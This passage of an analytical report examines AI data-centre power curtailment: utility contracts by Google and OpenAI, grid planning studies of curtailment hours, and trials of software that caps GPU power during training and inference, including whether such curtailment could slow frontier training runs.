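The critics were somewhat more positive after the approval. Bob Sherrier of the Southern Environmental Law Center told AJC that the deal was a "step in the right direction" but had exposed big problems with the contracts. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch, a consumer group, said the benefits rested on "theoretical assumptions". The Current reports that Georgia Conservation Voters thought the deal might be at the cutting edge of data-centre regulation, but only if the commissioners enforce it when they set rates in 2028.

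### Google's agreements with utilities

By March 2026, Google's long-term energy contracts with utilities in several US states included a total of 1 GW of demand response, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, names five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy in Michigan.

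Google is more specific than OpenAI about its method. Terrell writes that the company can "limit or shift a portion of machine learning (ML) workloads" in its data centres, which means doing less of the work for a while or doing it at another time or place. He adds that there are limits to how flexible a data centre can be and that only certain locations will offer this service.

Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes a demonstration with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, in which Google reduced the power used by machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024. Google then used the same approach in its agreements with I&M and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Three events at one utility are a small sample, but Google did cut computing during them, whereas OpenAI's Georgia contract cannot produce any cuts before 2028.

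The public knows most about the I&M contract, which covers Google's $2 billion data-centre campus in Fort Wayne, Indiana. I&M filed it on 30 July 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity*, and the state regulator approved it on 29 April 2026. New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning*, citing the filings, reports that Google cuts its electricity use at peak times by moving non-urgent computing, particularly machine learning. Google also transfers clean generating capacity to I&M, which counts it towards the supply PJM requires it to have. The order by the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) records testimony that the two measures together reduce I&M's long-term need for power plants.

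The DTE agreement is for a proposed 1 GW campus in Van Buren Township, Michigan. A Google spokesperson told Latitude Media that 350 MW of that would be available for demand response. Google's 1 GW demand-response total presumably includes this 350 MW, since DTE is on Terrell's list. If so, about a third of the total depends on a campus that was still only proposed.

Michigan's regulator was still considering the DTE contracts in June 2026, when the state's Attorney General argued that the 20-year terms did not adequately protect other customers from the costs (*AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal*, 2026). DTE asked for a decision by 10 September, according to Planet Detroit. Environmental groups in the case wanted a guarantee that DTE had a plan to bring renewable energy online for the site.

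In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) approved DTE's contracts for a 1,383 MW data centre in Saline Township, a project of Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital. One condition was that DTE update its procedures for shedding load in an energy emergency. A regulator can therefore use contract approval to get a utility to change its emergency plans, even if the customer has not offered any flexibility.

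### OpenAI's wider promises

OpenAI had argued for flexible data centres before it announced the Georgia deal. In comments to FERC on 5 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a "Grid Flexibility Initiative" that it wanted to deploy "where possible". The company said that AI data centres could support the grid in extreme heat or cold if they had their own generation or could reduce their consumption at peak times. It also urged FERC to make large connections faster and more predictable. The filing does not commit OpenAI to any number of megawatts or hours, and it does not mention pausing a training run.

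According to Bisnow, OpenAI pledged in January 2026, as part of its "Stargate Community" plans, to pursue measures that would let its sites draw less power from a stressed grid. The Grid Protectors Program followed on 2 November. NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026) reports that OpenAI will try to agree with utilities and regulators how much each future US campus can reduce its demand, how quickly and for how long. The Georgia contract is the programme's first model, and OpenAI has not named a second campus.

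OpenAI's Grid Protectors programme applies only to future campuses, so it does not cover the sites where the company trains its models today. OpenAI says its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is already training frontier models. The company could extend the programme to Abilene later, and Texas's own rules may apply there anyway.

### The AI Energy Management Alliance

Emerald AI, a start-up that makes data centres more flexible, launched the AI Energy Management Alliance with Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA on 16 September 2026. The alliance had 18 members at launch, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* by Emerald AI's chief executive (Sivaram, 2026). *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the members include Anthropic and power companies such as Constellation, AES and NRG.

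The alliance lobbies for contract terms that would have sites agree, before they connect, how they will curtail their use and respond to emergencies. It also wants technical standards for measuring performance and sharing operating data. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, calls the approach "technology-neutral and performance-based". A utility would assess how fast, how long and how predictably a site responds, whatever hardware or software the site uses. Under such a standard, a battery that replaces 100 MW of grid power for two hours would count the same as a 100 MW cut in computing over the same period. If these terms became standard, a utility would have no reason to ask what the chips were doing during a curtailment.

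### What the companies get in return

A company might accept curtailment in exchange for an earlier connection, a lower price or public acceptance. The table shows what is known about each.

| Commitment | Earlier connection | Lower price | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Georgia Power | No public term links curtailment to the connection date | Unknown; OpenAI says it pays the full cost of service | A central aim |
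| Google and I&M | I&M says the deal avoids grid upgrades | Discounted rates when Google cuts its use | A secondary aim |
| Google's later contracts | Yes, according to Google | Not public | A secondary aim |
| Grid Protectors | Possible, depending on each agreement | None announced | A central aim |
| OpenAI's comments to FERC | The main request | Not requested | A secondary aim |
| AI Energy Management Alliance | The main request | Connection charges that reflect avoided upgrades | A secondary aim |

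Google's contracts are the clearest evidence that companies get something in return for agreeing to cut their power use. Terrell describes demand response in the Arkansas, Minnesota and Michigan contracts as a way for new data centres "to connect more rapidly". Burke (2026) reports that in Indiana, I&M will also give Google discounted rates when it cuts back. Neither company has published the size of the discount.

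It is harder to tell what OpenAI gets in return in Georgia. According to Mondaq, a December 2025 settlement required Georgia Power to discuss flexibility with its large customers, including possible "cost saving opportunities". OpenAI may therefore pay less in exchange for the 1,000 MW, but the redactions make this impossible to check. Using less electricity may also save OpenAI little, because Georgia requires large customers to pay a minimum bill if it is higher than their normal charges.

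Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* suggests that flexibility would let OpenAI's sites start sooner, but the public Georgia terms contain no such promise. There is better evidence that public acceptance is a reason to offer flexibility. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said companies would get approvals only if they were "actually doing right by these communities". The week before, New York's governor had signed an order aimed at a one-year moratorium on new data centres by large technology companies.

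In Engadget's *NVIDIA and Google's new coalition wants to speed up AI data center*, Sivaram says the alliance wants a "faster and larger grid connection" for flexible sites. He adds that regulators should hold the sites to their commitments. Enforcement matters because a site has less reason to keep its promise once it is connected, unless it faces a penalty such as the suspension of service that PJM has proposed.

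### Megawatts and machine learning

None of the public terms of these contracts requires a company to slow or stop a training run. The published terms in Georgia are stated only in megawatts and don't make clear whether the site must use less power or only take less from the grid. Georgia Power says in one sentence that OpenAI will "reduce its power use" and in another that the utility can reduce the energy it delivers. If the second description is binding, OpenAI could use batteries or generators to keep every chip running, and it is considering both for its Grid Protectors sites. To replace 1,000 MW for four hours, it would need batteries that could deliver 4,000 MWh, or generators with a combined output of 1,000 MW.

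Even if OpenAI had no on-site power and met the full curtailment by reducing computing, the completed Georgia campus would still draw 2,200 MW. That is more than twice Epoch AI's power estimate for the computing equipment at New Carlisle, although the 2,200 MW also includes cooling. A very large training run could continue throughout the curtailment.

Google's contracts come closer to what a government would need for an oversight pause, because the company has said it will cut machine-learning work. But "machine learning" covers small experiments and data processing as well as the training of a frontier model. The Indiana filings refer to non-urgent tasks, and a company is unlikely to classify its most important training run as non-urgent. Google can also shift the work to another site, which helps the local grid but may not delay the model.

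Some companies may avoid these contracts altogether by building sites with no grid connection, where a utility would have no supply to curtail. Planners often add up the possible grid draw of a site's computers, batteries and generators, as if all of them would draw power at once. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, the resulting costs and delays have led many developers to explore off-grid sites.

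## What planning models say about speed and hours of curtailment

Georgia Power and OpenAI have not said how many hours a year the utility may curtail the Effingham campus. Researchers' estimates for similar sites range from about 30 hours a year for a single well-placed site to several hundred if many curtailable data centres connect in the same region.

### From a demand curve to gigawatts

The calculation starts from a record of a region's hourly power use over a year. In the earlier example, a region that can supply 100 GW has demand above 99 GW in 40 hours. In those hours, a new 1 GW data centre only has to cut its use by the amount above 99 GW, so if other customers are using 99.3 GW, it cuts 0.3 GW. If the cuts average 0.25 GW, it loses 10 GWh over the 40 hours, or 0.11% of the 8,760 GWh it could have used that year.

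A planner can then increase the size of the new load until the share it loses reaches a chosen limit. Written out, the spare capacity L at a curtailment rate r is the value that satisfies:

sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) = r × 8,760 × L

Here D is existing demand in each hour and P is the highest demand the system can serve.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) did this for 22 grid operators that together serve 95% of US peak demand. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024, took each operator's highest summer and winter demand as its limits, and averaged the results over the nine years.

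| Share of the new load's energy given up | New load the US could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

These systems have room for new load because their average demand is only about 53% of peak. At a 0.5% curtailment rate, PJM could add 18 GW and MISO 15 GW.

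Curtailment rates are easy to misread because they are shares of energy, not time. *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* (Plautz, 2025) reported that nearly 100 GW would fit if data centres turned down for less than 44 hours a year. That is 0.5% of 8,760 hours, but it would be correct only if the sites shut down completely each time. In the Duke results, they would face some cut in 177 hours, mostly a shallow one. On average, the new load keeps at least half its power in 88% of those hours and at least three quarters in 60%.

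These depths are calculated rather than assumed. At the 0.5% rate, the new load would still have to cut its use by more than half for about 22 hours a year. In the hour of a region's record demand, it would have to drop to zero, because existing customers were already using all the power the model allows. A developer that planned for the nine-year average could therefore face much heavier curtailment in a single year.

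Norris and colleagues caution that their figures are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid can add, since they ignored transmission lines and the time power plants need to change output. But they also left out the reserve that operators hold above past peaks, which makes the estimate too low. They counted a switch to on-site generators as curtailment, so the 76 GW doesn't depend on slowing any computers.

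The study lists no funder. Its lead author, Tyler Norris, has since taken an energy policy role at Google, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*.

### Six sites in PJM

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) models the transmission lines that the Duke study left out. It places a 500 MW data centre at each of six candidate sites in turn, all in the territory of one unnamed PJM utility.

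The study used three linked models. The first simulated the utility's network for every hour of a year and tested whether it could keep working after losing any single generator, major line or large transformer. An hour counted as curtailed if the network failed this test with the data centre at full power. The second model calculated the cheapest mix of equipment to get the site through those hours. The third covered all of PJM in 2030 and estimated when the region would run short of power plants.

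| Site (code name) | Power available at all hours | Hours cut because of lines | Longest such cut | Total hours cut a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark and Snake | 500 MW | 0 | None | About 32 |
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 4 hours | About 39 |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 4 hours | About 43 |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 5 hours | About 45 |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 16 hours | About 67 |

The totals include about 32 hours a year when PJM as a whole lacks enough generation. The team added the hours from the two kinds of shortage because it could not tell how often they would overlap. Even at Hare, full grid power was available for more than 99% of the year.

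Hours without generation come in two or three events a year, mostly in extreme weather. An event can last about 16 hours, much longer than the two-hour average in the Duke study. A battery can cover two hours fairly easily, but covering 16 requires generators or reducing computing.

The study's headline finding, that flexible sites can connect three to five years sooner, comes from assumed timelines, not from the models. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that a data centre and its basic connection take two years to build and that new power plants and major lines take five to seven, and the finding is the difference between the two. At the short end of the American Transmission Company's range, flexibility would save almost no time.

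Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, but the three organisations that produced it say the conclusions are their own. Two of them, Camus and encoord, sell software for flexible connections. The hourly results are probably the least open to bias because they use the utility's operating data, although outsiders cannot check them while the utility is anonymous. The timelines and revenue figures leave much more room for favourable choices.

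### What the site has to bring

The two-year timeline also requires the data centre to supply its own capacity for the firm part of its service. PJM credits a power source only with the output it can count on when supply is tightest. In the study, that is 6% of full output for solar, 23% for wind, 46% for four-hour batteries and 83% for gas generators. To get 118 MW of credit from solar, a data centre therefore has to contract for about 2,000 MW of panels, four times its own size. Koala would also need 202 MW of gas generators on site.

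For the curtailable part, the team assumed that a site could cut its computing by 25% for up to ten hours at a time and 20 hours a year, at no cost. Trials on real clusters have tested how far computing can be turned down, but the 25% here is a model input. This flexibility would be just enough to cover Koala's line-related cuts without batteries or generators.

Hare needs much more equipment, optimally about 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 MW of gas generators, though the sizes vary slightly between parts of the study. Its longest line-related cut, 16 hours, would leave it 2,299 MWh short. Full batteries would supply about 620 MWh and the generators about 770 MWh, and ten hours of reduced computing would save about 1,090 MWh. Hare would need all three, which together come to about 2,480 MWh.

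A regional shortage could be harder to get through. If PJM withdrew all of Hare's curtailable power for 16 hours, the site would be about 3,900 MWh short at its average load. It would have to install larger equipment, run its ordinary backup generators or stop more of its computing. Brancucci and colleagues acknowledge that exceptionally long or severe events could require more equipment.

The aim of all this equipment is to keep the data centre running normally through the cuts, including any training run.

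### Years gained against hours lost

The study assumes a data centre earns $8 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW site would earn $4 billion a year, or about $457,000 an hour.

- Connecting three years sooner brings in 3 × $4 billion = $12 billion.
- Going completely dark for Hare's 67 hours costs 67 × $457,000 = about $31 million a year, or $92 million over the three years.

The loss is less than 1% of the gain. Even if the curtailment continued for 25 years, the site would lose about 70 days of operation, compared with the 1,095 it gained. The actual loss could be smaller because most cuts are partial, or larger because a stopped training run may lose more than the hours it is off.

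Brancucci and colleagues put the lifetime cost of the equipment and capacity at $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion per site, far more than the cost of the lost hours. They estimate that connecting three years sooner would bring in $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion in extra operating profit, for a net gain of $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion. A site that connected only one year sooner would lose money, as would one that connected two years sooner if revenue were $4 million per megawatt.

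The profit figures are EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation. This makes the result look better than it should, because chips lose value quickly and a company that opens three years sooner must also buy its chips three years sooner.

Letting chips sit idle may sometimes be cheaper than buying batteries. At the study's prices, Hare's batteries and generators would cost about $300 million before tax credits, roughly equal to the revenue that complete shutdowns would lose over ten years. If the curtailable service lasted only five years, a company might prefer to lose the computing, although the equipment would also lower its electricity bills. The study does not test this option because it caps computing cuts at 20 hours a year.

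Sceptics doubt that data centres will cut their use when asked, because each megawatt earns so much. On the same revenue figures, a megawatt earns $8 million a year, or about $900 an hour. PJM's capacity price for 2025/26, about $270 per megawatt per day, is only 1.2% of that revenue. Construction Dive reports that Isaac Barrow of the utility Portland General Electric said ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centres will respond.

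PJM's market monitor has raised a similar objection. The study's answer, as Latitude Media reports it, is that without curtailment companies would be waiting in line for a connection, not earning full revenue. This explains well why a company would agree to curtailment, but not why it would comply once connected.

Some utilities would rather not rely on data centres to comply. Silicon Valley Power, a city utility in California, wants full control of the breaker that can disconnect a flexible data centre. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, calls this "non-negotiable". Anuja Ratnayake of the Electric Power Research Institute says data centres find such control very hard to accept, because an abrupt cut could damage their hardware. She adds that the sudden loss of a gigawatt site would cause other problems on the grid.

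### A gigawatt site under connect-and-manage

Connect-and-manage rules let a site connect on curtailable terms before the grid upgrades are finished. Lu and Xu (2026), in *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage*, simulated how a company might run a large site under such rules.

Their site has a 200 MW battery and 1,100 MW of computing, divided into 550 MW for frontier training, 220 MW for smaller training and batch jobs, and 330 MW for inference. Every 15 minutes the site requests an amount of power, and the operator grants as much of it as the network can safely carry. The site divides that power among the three kinds of work. The site has no information about how the operator decides, so Lu and Xu trained a reinforcement-learning program on six months of Australian demand data to anticipate the cuts. They tested it on data from February 2024.

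| Way of requesting power | How often the operator cut the request | Frontier training completed | Batch training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety margin | 9.1% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Simple rule based on demand | 3.9% | 94.6% | 88.3% |
| Learned policy | 2.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% |

The fall from 9.1% to 2.8% is the difference between two ways of running the same site. The percentages measure how often the operator cut a request, not how much energy the site lost. The learned policy also avoids some cuts by requesting less power beforehand. It requested an average of 970 MW when demand was high and 1,063 MW when demand was low.

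The 2.8% figure is weak evidence of how often a real grid would curtail such a site, because Lu and Xu reduced the capacity of the simulated lines until cuts occurred about 3% of the time. When they assumed more uncertain demand, the figure rose to 10%, and batch work fell 10% to 15% behind schedule.

The 98.1% is measured against a target of 94% of full throughput, so frontier training reached about 92% of full throughput. A run that would take 30 days without limits would take between 32 and 33. Even frontier training slowed at times of high demand, when its throughput averaged 81% and fell to about 30% at the worst moments.

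Frontier training did so well largely because of the penalties Lu and Xu chose. The penalty for falling behind on it is twice the penalty for falling behind on batch training, so the program learned to cut batch work more deeply. Turning away inference requests carries the highest penalty per unit, and inference followed user demand. A company with different priorities would get a different result from the same grid. The model also assumes that chips can slow down and speed up again without any loss, including from restarts.

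In the model, idle frontier chips still draw 30% of their peak power, so completely halting the frontier run would cut its draw from 550 MW to 165 MW.

### When many sites connect

The Duke study models a region's new load as one block and leaves out transmission lines. The PJM study includes the lines, but its main results add only one new site at a time. Brancucci and colleagues also tested 700 MW at all six sites at once. Hours of curtailment caused by transmission limits rose from between 0 and 35 a year to between 4 and 166, depending on the site. The larger sites account for some of the increase, but the team attributes it mainly to congestion on a few lines.

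Taking a large load or generator offline can also affect the grid well beyond one utility. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Latitude Media that it can redirect power flows across PJM, so that lines in a different part of the region need upgrading.

PJM's forecasts suggest that its spare capacity could run out quickly. It expects about 24 GW of new data centres between 2025 and 2030, almost exactly the amount it could absorb at a 1% curtailment rate, according to the Duke study. At that rate, the average grid operator would have to curtail new loads during 366 hours a year. The comparison understates the pressure on PJM's spare capacity because it leaves out the 11 GW or so of other demand growth and 20 GW of plant closures that PJM also expects.

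The first sites to connect would therefore have the fewest hours of curtailment. They would keep that advantage if the newest site were always curtailed first, but if all sites shared the cuts, each new connection would add to every site's hours. A developer whose contract sets no annual limit on curtailment bears the risk of that increase.

Changes to the grid may sometimes help more than flexible data centres. In the PJM study, adjusting the lines' limits to the actual weather reduced Hare's line-related cuts to three hours a year, even with a 700 MW data centre. Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity Through Coordinated Grid and Data Center*, compared the two approaches on a small local network. Data centre flexibility increased the computing capacity that could connect by 2.1% to 5.4%, while grid-side measures, almost entirely rerouting power with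 switches, increased it by about 42% to 45%. Their data centre was only 10 to 16 MW, so the percentages may not apply to a 500 MW site on the transmission system.

### Emissions

Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, found that flexible data centres lowered the cost of the power system in every scenario they modelled, by up to 5% in Texas, according to Plautz. Emissions did not always fall. Moving computing out of peak hours can help a grid use more wind and solar power, but it also lets plants that run around the clock generate more, and where renewables are scarce these may be fossil-fuel plants.

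Shifting consumption to off-peak hours is much more demanding for data centres than a few dozen hours of cuts a year. They would have to shift more than 20% of their consumption, and sometimes about 50%, according to MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use*.

Rare cuts seem to have little effect on emissions. Brancucci and colleagues found that flexible connections barely changed PJM's emission rate, which they expect to rise by 2030 as coal plants run more. Hare's on-site equipment would raise that site's emissions by about 6%, but the solar and wind contracts it needs for its firm service would reduce them by far more.

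## How far AI computing can turn down its power

Software can reduce the power an AI cluster uses without switching the cluster off. In trials in Phoenix and London, it cut the power of small clusters by up to 40%, while the jobs marked as most important ran at close to full speed. A study of a much larger fleet in everyday use found that work the operator could drop immediately accounted for only about 6% of the fleet's total power.

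### Power caps and paused jobs

The software can cap the power of the chips or pause low-priority jobs.

When an operator lowers a chip's power cap, the chip slows its clock until its power draw is within the cap. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues measured the effect on NVIDIA's H200, a GPU rated at 700 watts, in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026). The cap slowed the chip's computing cores but left its memory running at almost full speed. A job that spends much of its time fetching data from memory therefore slows down less than one that spends its time on arithmetic. Neither kind of job needs a checkpoint, and the jobs kept training even at 200 watts, the lowest cap in the study.

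Pausing a job usually saves more power per chip, but the job stops making progress, and a training job has to save a checkpoint first. Idle chips also still draw some power. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) assumes that an idle GPU draws 20% of its rated power, so pausing a job on a 700-watt chip would save at most 560 watts. A scheduler can also move a job onto fewer GPUs, where it runs more slowly, but this requires a checkpoint too.

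### From the grid signal to the chip

In both trials, the software was Conductor, a control program made by Emerald AI. In London, a request from the grid specified the notice period, the size of the cut, its duration, and how fast the cluster had to ramp down and back up, according to EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that works with utilities. Conductor handles such a request in roughly this order:

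1. It estimates how much power each running job uses and how much a cap or a pause would save.
2. It checks each job's priority label to see how far the job may slow down.
3. It chooses a combination of caps and pauses that meets the target, and sends commands to the servers.
4. A small program on each server sets the new cap on its GPUs, or tells a training job to save a checkpoint and stop.
5. It compares new power readings with the target and adjusts.

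AI chips can change their power use almost immediately. In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) timed the process on three older NVIDIA V100 GPUs, using a separate program that skips the slower planning steps. The program looked up the new power limit in a prepared table within a millisecond of receiving the signal, and had written it to the chips by six milliseconds. Their power had nearly reached the new target after about 97 milliseconds, and the slowest of 90 attempts took 101. The fastest reserve service on the Nordic grid allows 700 milliseconds. If a cluster takes half a minute to respond, the delay probably comes from deciding which jobs to slow and ramping them down, not from the chips.

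When a site cuts its computing power, its total draw, which the grid operator measures at the meter, falls by a smaller percentage. This is because cooling pumps and fans have minimum speeds, so their power does not fall in proportion to the computing. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for computing and 20 MW for cooling and other overheads. If it cuts computing power by 30% and the overheads don't change, its grid draw falls by 25%. Constantinescu and Atienza cite a typical shortfall of four to seven percentage points for water-cooled supercomputing sites. They measured the response only at the chips, so they used a model of the cooling system to correct for the shortfall.

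### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which took place in May 2025 on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours, and then return to normal without overshooting its earlier level.

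It did this on 1 May and again on 3 May, when each utility's demand peaked. On the first day, Conductor paused some jobs and moved others onto fewer GPUs, without power caps. On the second, it combined caps with pauses. The team also replayed a California emergency from August 2020, and during the replay the cluster cut its power by 15% and then by another 10%. In all, the team ran 33 experiments of three to six hours each, with 212 jobs. Every experiment met its power target and stayed within the agreed limits on slowing jobs.

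Those limits were generous. The team put each job in one of four tiers, which allowed it to lose none of its average throughput during an experiment, or up to 10%, 25% or 50%. The table shows these limits for the four mixes of jobs, with each job weighted by the number of GPUs it used.

| Job mix | GPUs that had to keep full speed | Average slowdown allowed across the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 19% | 36% |
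| 50% training, 50% inference at full speed | 44% | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference that could slow down | 0% | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 13% | 38% |

These allowances are large enough that a 25% power cut could stay within them even if throughput also fell by 25%. The trial is good evidence that software can hit a power target precisely and share out the slowdown, but much weaker evidence of how much slowdown an AI developer would accept.

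Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model. Every pretraining job in the trial was in the tier that could lose half its throughput. These jobs used at most 64 GPUs and trained models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. A company would be unlikely to put its most important training run in that tier.

The trial also compared ways of sharing out the power cuts. Capping all jobs in proportion to their tolerance gave the highest average throughput, while pausing the most flexible jobs first affected the fewest jobs. A developer with one valuable run and many minor experiments might well prefer to pause the experiments so that the run could continue unaffected.

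Ten of the paper's 15 authors work at Emerald AI, which sells the software. NVIDIA also took part in the trial, and its *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* lists the start-up in NVIDIA's venture portfolio. The utilities set the power targets, which makes the power results harder to skew, but the team chose the job mixes and tiers in consultation with its industry partners.

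### The London trial

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day test of Conductor in London in December 2025, on 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs belonging to Nebius, a cloud company. The cluster drew about 130 kilowatts (kW), roughly as much as 400 British homes. Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would start or when, whereas in Phoenix the team had measured every job's power use beforehand.

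EPRI and National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, sent the cluster 22 requests through an online portal, some without warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets and ramp limits, and the cluster met all of them.

One test recreated the lightning strike of August 2019, after which Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In another test, it took about a minute to make a 40% cut requested without warning. Both responses would meet the five-minute deadline that PJM has proposed for its curtailable services.

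The requests also included cuts of between 10% and 40% that lasted from two to ten hours, but the ten-hour test that EPRI describes was a cut of only 10%. During that test, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal performance. Lower-priority jobs absorbed most of the slowdown, and Conductor moved some of them to off-peak hours. The test was much milder than the ten-hour, 25% cut in computing that the PJM planning study assumed.

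Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as running under production conditions, but EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* says Nebius's cluster was out of active production during the tests. The jobs were realistic, but presumably no customer was waiting for the results.

The jobs were also small. EPRI lists only fine-tuning jobs, which adjust a finished model with further training, though Williams and colleagues also mention some batch inference. In most experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour. This makes it easier to reduce power, because the scheduler can delay the next job instead of interrupting a current one. A training run that lasts for months has no such gaps between jobs.

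A 40% cut may not be enough for a curtailable connection either. EPRI notes that in Great Britain, the network company can cut a non-firm customer's power by up to 100% during faults, outages or high demand, usually without payment. A data centre with such a connection would need on-site power or the ability to stop computing completely.

EPRI designed the London tests around its Flex MOSAIC framework, which sorts large loads into five classes by how much notice they need and how deeply, how long and how often they can cut their power. More than 50 organisations have signed a letter supporting the framework, including Google, Meta and the grid operators MISO and SPP. The classes do not depend on the technology a site uses, and the AI Energy Management Alliance wants a standard that is neutral in the same way.

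The London partners also had a stake in the result, since National Grid is a strategic investor in Emerald AI (S&P Global, 2025). However, National Grid's engineers sent the requests without warning Emerald AI, which made this a fairly demanding test of the control software.

### Moving inference from Virginia to Illinois

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a company could move inference away from a strained grid. They used two Oracle clusters of 80 NVIDIA H100 GPUs each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and the other in Chicago. Each cluster drew about 60 kW and ran the same language model. A program sent incoming requests to whichever cluster could answer sooner.

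The team lowered the power limit in Ashburn to 375 watts per GPU over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the program moved about a tenth of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Chicago had a short delay until it brought more GPUs into service.

The test relieved the Virginia grid by moving work to Chicago, which added some load in Illinois. It used artificial requests from a benchmarking tool, and Chicago had spare GPUs. There might be nowhere to send the work if a heat wave covered both regions or if all of a company's sites were full. A company also can't move part of a synchronous training run this way.

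### What a power cap costs a training run

The Phoenix and London trials measured whether clusters met their power targets. To find out how much a power cap slows training, Colangelo and colleagues ran 131 training jobs on 8, 16 or 32 H200 GPUs, under caps ranging from 200 watts to the chips' full 700. They used four openly available models with between 21 billion and 71 billion parameters.

They summarised the results in a Power Flexibility Index. For each cap, they divided the share of power saved by the share of throughput lost, and then averaged the results over all the caps they tested:

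PFI = average of (1 − P / P_max) / (1 − T / T_max)

P and T are the job's power and throughput under a cap, and P_max and T_max are the uncapped values. For example, a job might draw 20 kW and process 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. If a cap reduces this to 14 kW and 80,000 tokens per second, the job uses 30% less power and loses 20% of its throughput, so its index is 1.5. An index of 1 means throughput falls in proportion to power, and a higher index means it falls by a smaller proportion.

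An operator can use the index in reverse to estimate the cost of a power cut:

share of throughput lost ≈ share of power cut / PFI

The results depended on the type of model and training. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

| Type of job | Median index | Throughput lost to a 30% power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models, pretraining and fine-tuning | 1.27 | about 24% |
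| Mixture-of-experts, pretraining | 1.43 | about 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts, fine-tuning | 2.10 | about 14% |

The index for individual jobs ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so none lost throughput faster than power on average. The mixture-of-experts jobs tended to use memory more heavily, and power caps barely slow memory. The difference between dense and mixture-of-experts pretraining was not statistically significant, and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning had only four sets of runs.

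For a dense model at the median, a three-hour, 30% cut in power would set training back by about 43 minutes. The Duke study's scenario with a 0.5% curtailment rate had 177 hours of cuts a year. If power were cut by 30% in all of those hours, the run would lose about 42 hours of training. Power caps alone might not be enough for the deepest cuts in that scenario.

The 24% is a rough guide because the index averages mild and severe caps together. In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues found that throughput fell only slightly under mild caps and more steeply under severe ones. The index also depends on which caps are included. When the later study left out the 300-watt and 400-watt measurements for its 8-GPU jobs, the typical index rose by about 11%.

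Each run lasted only 30 minutes, and the team measured the power used by the GPUs but not by the rest of the servers or the cooling. All five authors work at Emerald AI. A smaller set of runs on H100 GPUs gave similar values, with a median difference of 3.5%, so the pattern is probably not specific to one type of chip.

### Which jobs the software slows

A company with many jobs can use the index to decide where to cut power. Colangelo and colleagues simulated 500 workloads of 100 jobs each and compared several ways of reducing their total power. Cutting every job's power by the same percentage wasted throughput, because some jobs could take a deeper cut with little loss of throughput. For a mix of jobs like that of a real AI data centre, software that estimated each job's index and cut power more for the more flexible jobs recovered 63% of the avoidable loss at a 30% power cut.

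That mix contained many small fine-tuning jobs and a few large pretraining jobs. The fine-tuning jobs tended to have a higher index, so the software cut them more deeply and protected pretraining. This would suit most developers, but a government seeking an oversight pause would want the opposite. As the software gets better at limiting the disruption from a power shortage, shortages become less likely to slow the largest training runs.

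The software can estimate the index without identifying the job, using how heavily the job uses the GPU's memory, which the chip already reports. The estimate mostly reflects broad differences between types of job. Among the dense models, memory use did not predict which jobs were more flexible.

### A working fleet of 155,410 GPUs

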